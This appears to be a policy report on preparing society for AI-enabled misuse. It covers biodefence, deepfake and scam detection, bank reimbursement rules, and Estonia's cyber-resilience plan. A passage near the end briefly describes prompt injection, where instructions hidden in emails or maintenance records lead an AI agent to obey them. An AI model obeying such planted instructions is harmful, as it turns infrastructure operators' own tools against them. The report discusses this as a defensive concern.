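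**Protective equipment** can protect people who can't stay at home, such as nurses, electricians and lorry drivers. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles in a laboratory, but a poor fit lets unfiltered air in around the edges. Trials in daily life find smaller effects. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports on a trial of free masks and mask promotion covering 600 villages in Bangladesh. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. Most people in the trial still didn't wear a mask, so the result mainly reflects the effect of the campaign rather than how well a mask protects its wearer. A large American trial in 2019 found no significant difference in flu infections between health workers with N95 respirators and those with ordinary medical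 masks, but the workers wore them only near patients and could have caught flu elsewhere.

Respirator supply has been a larger problem than filter quality. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. At that rate, the stockpile would last about a day and a quarter. Reusable rubber or silicone respirators would make an adequate reserve easier to build, because a worker can use one for months with occasional filter changes.

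**Cleaning indoor air** protects people even if they do nothing. Ventilation replaces the air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes in it. Engineers measure all three in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room where an infected person keeps breathing out virus, raising the rate from one air change per hour to six cuts the eventual concentration to about a sixth. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five since 2023. People sitting close together benefit less, because they breathe each other's air before any system can clean it.

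*Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno et al., 2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms. Students in rooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74% less risk of infection than those in rooms with only windows. But just 316 classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and they weren't chosen at random, so those schools may have differed in other ways. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) reported a randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes. The lamps didn't significantly reduce the rate of infection, the trial's main measure, although there was a modest reduction in the total number of infections. The lamps were in shared areas, and residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

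A newer type of lamp uses far-UVC, a shorter ultraviolet wavelength that penetrates skin and eyes much less, so it can run while people are in the room. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a chamber and found that the lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98%, far more than ordinary ventilation could. Researchers still need to show that the lamps prevent infections in real buildings and that the ozone they produce stays at a safe level.

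**Vaccines and treatments** can have the largest effect, but usually arrive last. In 2020, 326 days passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, which was much faster than for any earlier disease. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of doing this in 100 days. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimated that meeting this goal would have prevented another 8.3 million deaths. In its model, a fast vaccine saved more lives when poorer countries could also manufacture and distribute it.

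Governments can buy vaccines against known threats in advance. The United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for every resident. For an unknown agent, governments can only prepare factories, trial networks and vaccine designs that need just a new genetic sequence. Existing drugs can help sooner than new ones. In June 2020, about three months after the British RECOVERY trial began, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Paxlovid, a new antiviral pill, was not authorized until December 2021.

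AI may shorten these delays, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. But designing a vaccine was already quick in 2020. Most of the 326 days went on trials and manufacturing, which faster design does little to shorten.

### Why biology may be harder to defend than software

Many experts believe that attackers have a larger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. A browser patch costs almost nothing to copy, while every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and accepted by the recipient. A contagious agent also spreads without further effort from the attacker. If cases double every four days, one case would become more than 33 million in 100 days. At that rate, even a vaccine that met the 100-day goal would come too late for many people.

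In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argued for physical barriers and early detection that don't depend on knowing the agent. A respirator catches particles because of their size, ultraviolet light damages any microbe's genes, and sequencing can reveal that a genetic fragment is becoming exponentially more common even if no database contains it. AI could therefore help an attacker design an agent that existing vaccines don't cover without making it any better at passing through a filter.

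Barriers also make the wait for a vaccine less dangerous. If they lengthen the doubling time from four days to 20, cases double only five times in 100 days, and one case becomes 32 instead of 33 million. This is the best argument that biological defence isn't hopeless, because barriers need no scientific breakthrough.

Respirators and air-cleaning equipment need to be in place before an attack, and they work best against airborne agents. They do little against diseases spread by insects or contaminated food. A disease with a long incubation period could also infect many people before anyone had a reason to put on a respirator, so sequencing would have to help there. 王 reports that Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, calls it only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation.

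Some of these defences are easier to maintain because they are useful even without an attack. Cleaning the air in schools, for example, may reduce absences from colds and flu. A stockpile of respirators has no such everyday use. The American government distributed about 85 million N95s from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

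## Can the public be prepared for AI-made scams, impersonation and propaganda?

Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice from an online video and phones his mother to beg for an urgent bank transfer. She might notice that the voice is fake. Her phone might warn her that the call isn't coming from her son's number. Or the call might fool her, but her bank might hold the payment long enough for her to ring her son. These outcomes correspond to three strategies: teaching people to spot deception, giving them signals about where content came from, and changing procedures so that deception does less harm when it succeeds.

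### How well do people recognise AI-made content?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance. In six, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people did do better than chance. Several of the studies had fewer than ten participants, so a failure to beat chance sometimes reflects a lack of data.

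People were best at detecting synthetic voices, doing better than chance in all three studies that tested this. But noticing that a voice sounds synthetic is different from noticing that it isn't the person it imitates. In one of those studies, 294 listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

How accurately people spot AI-made images depends heavily on which images researchers choose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked difficult examples, and 165 people averaged 54%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on portraits from two mid-2025 models and found an average of 85%. Two-thirds of their pool was AI-made, so someone who always answered "AI" could have scored about 67%. Among phone users, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or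 24 points between 25 and 65. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images overall, but the figure for single images ranged from 32% to 99%. The low end of that range matters more than the average because an attacker can make many images and use the most convincing one.

AI-made video is no easier to recognise. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made clips, all without sound. Participants judged 60% of the clips correctly, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Overall, they answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips, or slightly less than half of the total, so the averages don't show the general bias towards suspecting AI that Sarfraz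 and colleagues describe.

In nearly all these studies, people knew that some of the content might be fake, whereas scam victims usually don't. Ramos includes a small study of 21 women who chatted with a person or an AI. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when warned that it might be an AI, and 52% of the time without the warning.

### Can training improve detection?

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,112 Americans. Without a lesson, people recognised 61% of AI-made images. A written list of typical errors, such as inconsistent lighting, raised this to 69%, and the same list with example pictures raised it to 74%. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. None of the lessons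 had a significant effect two weeks later, but in a second study of 561 people, the illustrated list still helped after two weeks.

Such lessons can also make people distrust real pictures. Geissler and colleagues conclude that theirs did not, but their statistical tests were inconclusive. After the illustrated lesson, people accepted 80% of real images as real, compared with 84% in the untrained group. In the second study, the illustrated lesson produced no such drop, but the game reduced the figure from 83% to 75%.

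A small drop matters because most pictures people see are real. If 50 of every 1,000 images were fake and the first study's averages held, the illustrated lesson would help someone catch about six more fakes (37 instead of 31), but they would also reject about 38 more real images (190 instead of 152).

### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The study followed 19,789 employees for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails. Employees who clicked saw either one of four kinds of lesson or just an error page, chosen at random.

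Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once. The yearly security course, mandatory for all employees, made no measurable difference.

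A two-point improvement does little for an organisation when one click is enough to let an attacker in. If 20 people receive an email and each has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95%. With a 12% chance each, it is 92%. (This assumes that they decide independently.)

The effect was weak partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half the visits ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that phishing training at another company worked mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat. If so, a one-line warning might achieve as much as a lesson and take less time.

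Training may even backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 phishing tests that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. After adjusting for differences between employees, they estimated that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised a person's chance of clicking in the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences emboldens people. But everyone who clicked got a lesson, so the data can't separate the lesson's effect from the click's. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase. Reporting is useful even if most people never do it, because one report can lead the security team to delete the message from every inbox.

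### Warning people about manipulation in advance

Psychological inoculation, or prebunking, teaches people about a misleading argument or technique before they meet it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how long the protection lasts. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores normally vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

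| Type of warning | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six manipulation techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Short video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not shown | 0.23 |

How well people remembered the warning was the best predictor of how long it worked, and a reminder after about nine days helped. A public campaign would therefore have to repeat its message, perhaps every few weeks.

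In these experiments, the researchers asked people to judge claims or posts. On social media, people have to remember the lesson unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four trials of a video about emotional manipulation, in which 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts in only one trial, by 0.16 standard deviations. The feed in that trial consisted entirely of posts that researchers had written to test this one technique. When the feed contained real tweets, the video had no reliable effect on likes or shares. Google has shown videos of this kind to millions of people, but view counts are little evidence of how well the videos protect people.

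Players of *Bad News*, the game in the table, rate false headlines as less reliable afterwards, but this could be because they have become more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* found that Indian players became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and an earlier reanalysis of several studies concluded that players mostly became more sceptical.

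A lesson on misinformation can avoid making people doubt true claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people common persuasion strategies and reminded them that a persuasive claim may still be true. In their trial with 749 Americans, belief in true claims stayed the same. But people's ability to tell true claims from AI-written false ones improved by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. People did improve on topics they said they knew little about, where a new rumour is most likely to mislead them.

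### Signals about where content came from

Veo 3 adds Google's SynthID watermark to its videos, so a detector could identify clips that most of Sarfraz and colleagues' participants took for real. SynthID slightly changes pixels, sounds or a text model's choice of words in a pattern that software can recognise. Finding the pattern is strong evidence that a participating AI tool made or edited the content. Google said in late 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items. A missing watermark doesn't show that content is real, since scammers can use other tools.

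Signed content records, such as the industry standard Content Credentials, help honest people prove where their content came from. The camera or editing program signs its record with a secret key, so anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera can photograph a screen or a staged event. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the device. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera hadn't taken.

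Few people see the content records attached to AI-made media. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where most people wouldn't look. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, names standardisation and adoption as the main barriers to using watermarks and content records against abusive images.

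Crowd-written notes address a post's claims rather than how it was made. On X, volunteers propose corrections, and the platform displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that a note cut further reposts by about 46%. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Notes also can't help with private phone calls or emails.

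Labels and signed records can mislead people about content that lacks them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) describes an experiment with more than 5,000 people in which putting warnings on some false headlines led people to believe the unmarked ones more. If most AI-made videos carried a label, a scammer's unlabelled video might look more genuine for the same reason. Signed records could have the opposite effect, casting doubt on real footage from an old phone that doesn't create them. Until nearly all content carries a label or signed record, the safest rule is to draw no conclusion from a missing one.

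### Procedures that make deception cheaper to survive

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were AI-made fakes, and the employee sent about US$25 million to the criminals. The employee might have prevented the loss by hanging up and calling the officer on a number the company already had. This check works however good the fake is, as long as the criminals don't control that number. Families can do the same, or agree on a secret question.

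Banks can add protection that doesn't depend on the customer being suspicious. A payee check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warns of a mismatch. It helps against false invoices, but criminals can use an account in a plausible name or coach victims to ignore the warning. Delaying a payment gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Delays also affect honest payments, which can be serious for someone buying a house.

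Liability rules decide who bears the loss when a scam succeeds. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per case. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable.

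Singapore's narrower Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes banks compensate victims of certain phishing scams if the banks neglected specific duties, such as pausing risky transactions for 12 hours after someone sets up a new security token. If the bank met its duties but a telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company must pay. Under a law Australia passed in February 2025, banks, telecoms companies and online platforms can face large fines for weak precautions, but victims aren't guaranteed refunds.

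The figures below come from the trade body UK Finance, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre and the Singapore police. The British figures cover only payments that victims made themselves, so the totals aren't comparable between countries.

| Country | Main change | Losses before | Losses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Reimbursement rule, October 2024 | £460 million in 2023, £451 million in 2024 | £258 million in the first half of 2025 |
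| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | A$3.1 billion in 2022 | A$2.0 billion in 2024 |
| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework, December 2024 | S$1.1 billion in 2024 | S$456 million in the first half of 2025 |

British losses in the first half of 2025 were 12% higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Investment scams, which tend to involve large sums, accounted for much of the increase. The rule did better at compensating victims, which was its more direct purpose. In the rule's first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in the cases it covered. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, victims got back 62% of all such losses.

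Australia had the largest fall in losses, about a third in two years, before the 2025 law and before most Australian banks offered payee checks. During those years, the authorities took down thousands of fake investment websites, banks restricted payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and telecoms companies blocked more scam messages. Any of these measures may have helped, and criminals may also have changed targets. Losses can fall substantially without compulsory refunds, as they did in Australia.

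In Singapore, scam losses in the first half of 2025 were about 13% lower than a year earlier. The new framework can explain little of this fall because it excludes payments that victims authorised, and victims transferred the money themselves in more than four-fifths of the cases reported in 2024. The full-year figure for 2024 also includes S$125 million lost by a single victim. None of the three countries' totals separates scams that used AI from the rest, and attributing a fall to one measure would also require a comparison group.

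### Sexual deepfakes

The harm of a fake nude image can't be fully undone, whereas a bank can refund stolen money. Detection and labels do little for the victim, because classmates or colleagues may keep passing the image around even after it is proven fake. Removing the image quickly and keeping it from reappearing help the most.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal intimate images swiftly once they know about them.

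A legal duty seems to make platforms much more likely to remove intimate images. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on, and X removed all 25 within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. The test was small and covered one platform, but repeating it would be a good way to check compliance with the new Act, which doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they meet on time.

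In early 2026, AI-made images showed how quickly they can overwhelm a removal system that depends on victims' requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that X's AI model Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Victims can't request the removal of images they don't know about, and 48 hours is long enough for thousands of people to copy an image. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January.

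Victims also need a way to block images without contacting every website. StopNCII, a free service from a British charity, uses the victim's own device to create a digital fingerprint of an image. It sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block matching copies. It doesn't work on sites that don't take part, and it can't detect a new fake made from a different photograph.

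### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 show how common AI-made political content has become. Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

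By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Disclosure might not have made the videos much less persuasive, however. Geissler and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling text as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive.

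These figures measure exposure, not persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. But human-made political advertising has little effect itself. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. A convincing deepfake just before polling day could work differently from an ordinary ad. To find out whether the ads of 2026 changed any votes, researchers would need to compare voters who saw them with similar voters who didn't.

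## What must institutions be able to do, and who pays for it?

A bank can hold a suspicious payment only if its software flags it, someone is on duty to review it, and the law allows the delay. Hospitals, utilities and governments need similar preparations. Before an attack, they have to work out how to keep essential services running, detect problems, decide who is in charge, warn the public truthfully, restore disrupted services and learn from the event.

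England's National Health Service had done only part of this when the WannaCry ransomware struck in May 2017. WannaCry encrypted files on computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for who should do what, but had never tested it locally. During the attack, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response, and some staff used WhatsApp because they had lost their email. AI played no part in WannaCry, but if it makes attacks cheaper, they would expose such weaknesses more often.

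### Estonia's six policies

Estonia has prepared for national cyberattacks since it suffered the first one in 2007. In June 2026, ten experts from its government, companies and universities published *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a plan for states in the same position. The goal is to make attacks "non-decisive", meaning that an intruder may get in without causing a crisis. The white paper's recommendations are not law, although Estonia already does some of what it describes. Raieste works for Nortal, a company that builds digital services for governments and could profit if other countries followed the advice.

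The first step in the plan is to choose which services must not fail. Raieste and colleagues argue that a state can't defend anything well if it defends everything to the same standard. They divide a country's services into three tiers and call the top one the **Minimum Viable State**.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population registers, control of the power grid and water supply, emergency lines, settlement of payments between banks | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
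| Regulated essential services | Tax and benefits, ports, most healthcare, large banks | Hours to days | Legal security duties, audits and published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small firms, local council offices, consumer websites | Longer, within limits | Basic security, encouraged through purchasing rules, insurance and consumer law |

A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten life, public order, the constitution, the financial system or national trust. Raieste and colleagues want a law that names these functions and caps their number, because every ministry has a reason to put its own services on the list. For each function, the state should keep a register of suppliers and dependencies, and regularly practise running the function without them. The fallback might be a paper process, a second system or one shared with allies.

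PCAST, a council of scientists that advises the US president, had earlier made a similar recommendation, calling for "minimum viable delivery objectives" for services essential to daily life. Estonia also plans for much longer disruptions. ERR News' *Estonia must be self-sufficient for 30 days if outside links severed* describes a national security strategy that counts energy, communications, food, fuel, healthcare and public broadcasting among the population's essential needs. A backup that starts within minutes would be little help in a 30-day disruption if it had fuel for only a few days.

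The next policy protects the systems people use to check whether something is genuine, such as digital identities, electronic signatures and official registers. If a criminal forges a minister's order, the recipient should be able to check the signature within seconds. Relying on a few shared systems makes them attractive targets, so Raieste and colleagues want several independent versions of the most important ones. Estonia needed them in 2017, when a flaw in its identity card chips forced it to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 cards. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were.

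Minimum security standards are meant to remove the easiest ways in, such as default passwords and unpatched software. Independent auditors would check the most important systems, and a regulator could order an unsafe one out of service, as aviation authorities ground aircraft. Shutting down a hospital's records system might do more harm than the flaw, so the regulator could instead order a switch to a tested fallback. The regulator's power would be temporary and open to quick court review. Ordering a switch only helps if the fallback works, so this policy depends on the rehearsals in the first one.

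Defenders also need permission to act quickly. Raieste and colleagues propose laws that authorise specific emergency actions in advance and have a court review them afterwards. Within these rules, AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. It might disconnect one infected laptop, for example, but leave a named official to decide whether to isolate a whole hospital. This limit matters because acting on a false alarm can cut off a hospital or freeze payments. Officials would also keep a live map of the country's digital systems so that they know what they are defending. It would be valuable to attackers too, so it would need the same protection as the top tier. Officials would retire systems that nobody owns and limit how many internet connections each regulated organisation may keep open.

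The fifth policy treats professionals, reservists, students, small firms and ordinary citizens as a national workforce for cyber defence. Countries would share specialists who are too rare for each country to employ its own. The advice for citizens is to check the channel a message came through before believing it. For example, someone who sees a minister's announcement in a video can look for it on the ministry's official website.

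Finally, public bodies and essential operators should disclose serious incidents within 24 hours, through a channel people already know. Taiwan's ministries aim to answer a false rumour within about an hour, and Sweden has had an agency for countering foreign manipulation since 2022. Raieste and colleagues also want independent oversight of defensive tools to prevent their use for surveillance of citizens. Estonians can already see which officials have looked up their personal data.

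Early disclosure is risky because, after one day, investigators may not know what the attackers took or whether they still have access. A confident statement that later proves wrong could damage trust more than a short delay. Officials can reduce this risk by saying what they don't yet know and withholding technical details that would help other attackers.

The six policies fit together well, but most of the evidence for them comes from Estonia's experience. No country has tested the full set, and Raieste and colleagues don't estimate what it would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

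### AI as a weapon and AI as a weak point

The Estonian plan is mainly about people attacking a country with AI. Infrastructure operators create another risk when they install AI themselves. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates malicious use of AI against infrastructure from vulnerabilities and failures in the AI that operators have adopted. For example, an intruder using AI to break into a water utility is misuse, while the utility's own AI misreading a sensor and shutting off the pumps is a failure.

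*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focuses on AI that has been adopted in the United States. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle with. An AI failure at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but one in a utility's control system could leave people without power or water. AI is also becoming essential to managing the power grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and telecommunications. In a large blackout, grid operators might therefore lose the AI they rely on to restore power.

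Societal readiness as defined here excludes failures without an attacker, but the AI that institutions adopt affects readiness in two ways. First, it gives attackers a new target. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a maintenance record, and the agent may obey them. Second, it can make it harder for people to take over when systems fail. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which leaves fewer chances for people to intervene. A utility that plans to run its pumps by hand in an emergency needs to keep enough employees who know how.

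American work on defending infrastructure against attacks still consists mostly of recommendations. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. (OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that controls physical machinery such as valves and turbines.) The coalition is an industry group, so its members may benefit from higher spending on security. A separate 100-day project on the functions that keep people alive will present its findings on 9 December, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026).

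### Who has to report an attack?

Reporting an attack can protect organisations the attackers haven't reached yet. Suppose intruders get into a water company through a flaw in its remote-access software. The company tells the national cyber response team, which passes the technical signs of the attack to other water companies and asks the software's maker to fix the flaw. The other companies can then look for the same signs in their own systems. If the first company stays silent to protect its reputation, each of the others has to detect the attack on its own.

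Several laws now require such reports. The table covers the main European duties and one from California, where many AI developers are based.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of essential and important services | Incidents that cause or could cause serious disruption, loss or harm | National response team or regulator | 24 hours |
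| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting from September 2026 | Makers of digital products | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the model | EU AI Office | No undue delay; two days for serious disruption of infrastructure under the code of practice |
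| California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, including catastrophic harm | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The first two laws sensibly apply whether or not the attacker used AI, because a water company usually can't tell how an intruder wrote the malicious code, and the urgent task is the same either way. But this makes the reports a poor guide to how often people misuse AI. A developer may know about the misuse if the attacker used its service, but the AI laws mainly require reports of serious harm. A developer that closes the account of someone planning an attack on a hospital may have no legal duty to report the attempt, even though a warning would be most useful then.

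A US federal law passed in 2022 gives infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It leaves the detailed rules to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for writing them.

The response team can turn reports into warnings only if it has people to read them, remove confidential details and send out something that a small utility can use. A company under attack may also have to send different forms to several authorities, which takes time away from stopping the attack. A single form would help, as would a rule that lets the company report what it knows and correct it later.

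### Why readiness gets too little money

Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Simons and colleagues write that organisations tend to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. In an invented example, a hospital could spend €1 million on offline backups and on separating its networks. This would save the hospital an expected €0.6 million in losses from attacks. It would also save €1.4 million for others, including patients who would otherwise miss treatment and nearby hospitals that would have to take them in. The total benefit would be twice the cost, but the hospital would lose €0.4 million by paying for the project.

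The same problem affects a volunteer who maintains free software. Thousands of companies may benefit when the volunteer spends a weekend repairing a flaw, but none of them has to pay for it. Success is also hard to see, because after a year without an attack, a finance director can't easily tell whether the backups deterred attackers or nobody tried.

There are five main ways to close the hospital's €0.4 million gap.

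| Method | Effect in the hospital example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | A grant of €0.4 million covers the gap | The money may stop when political attention moves on |
| Legal duty | The hospital has to carry out the project and find the full €1 million | It may cut patient care or comply only on paper |
| Liability | If the hospital had to compensate half of the harm to others, the project would save it €1.3 million | Court cases are slow, and damages could ruin a hospital that criminals have just attacked |
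| Insurance | The insurer can offer a discount, but only for losses that it covers | If the policy covers only the hospital's own losses, the discount is too small |
| Contributions from AI developers | A fund or a free service covers the gap | Voluntary help can end, and the donor chooses who gets it |

Legal duties are the most dependable of these for organisations that can afford to comply, because nobody has to estimate the harm to others case by case. But an unfunded duty works poorly for a small rural hospital or a town's water service. They also need public money, preferably for salaries as well as equipment, because someone has to test the backups every month.

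Liability makes more sense for companies that sell insecure software than for the hospitals that buy it, because the seller can fix a flaw once for every customer. A new EU directive moves in this direction by treating software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Without that exemption, many volunteers would probably stop publishing their work.

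Insurers can require good security before they sell a policy, and they have improved safety this way in the past. American fire insurers funded the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products. However, insurers struggle with attacks that hit many customers at once, because they have to pay all the claims together. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks, so governments still have to plan for the largest attacks.

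### What governments and AI developers have promised

Some public money goes to research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched an £8.5 million grant programme in 2024 for work on making society more resilient to AI risks, including deepfakes and cyberattacks. The first phase offered up to £200,000 each to around 20 projects. These grants can help identify which defences work, but they are far too small to pay for deploying them nationwide.

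Programmes that pay for defences directly are larger. In 2021 the US Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the cybersecurity of state and local governments. The EU has given its cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years to run a reserve of private incident-response firms, which member states can call on during a large attack. Both programmes protect against attackers who use AI, though neither is specifically about AI.

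The largest reported sum is a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI developer OpenAI. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describes all of it as money for resilience. But Taylor, in the Foundation's own *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, describes it as a commitment to both AI resilience and curing diseases. The Foundation has not published how it will divide the money.

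The resilience part is also broader than readiness. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names four initial areas: biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The first two largely count as readiness against misuse, but research on making models behave reliably and most research on how children use chatbots do not.

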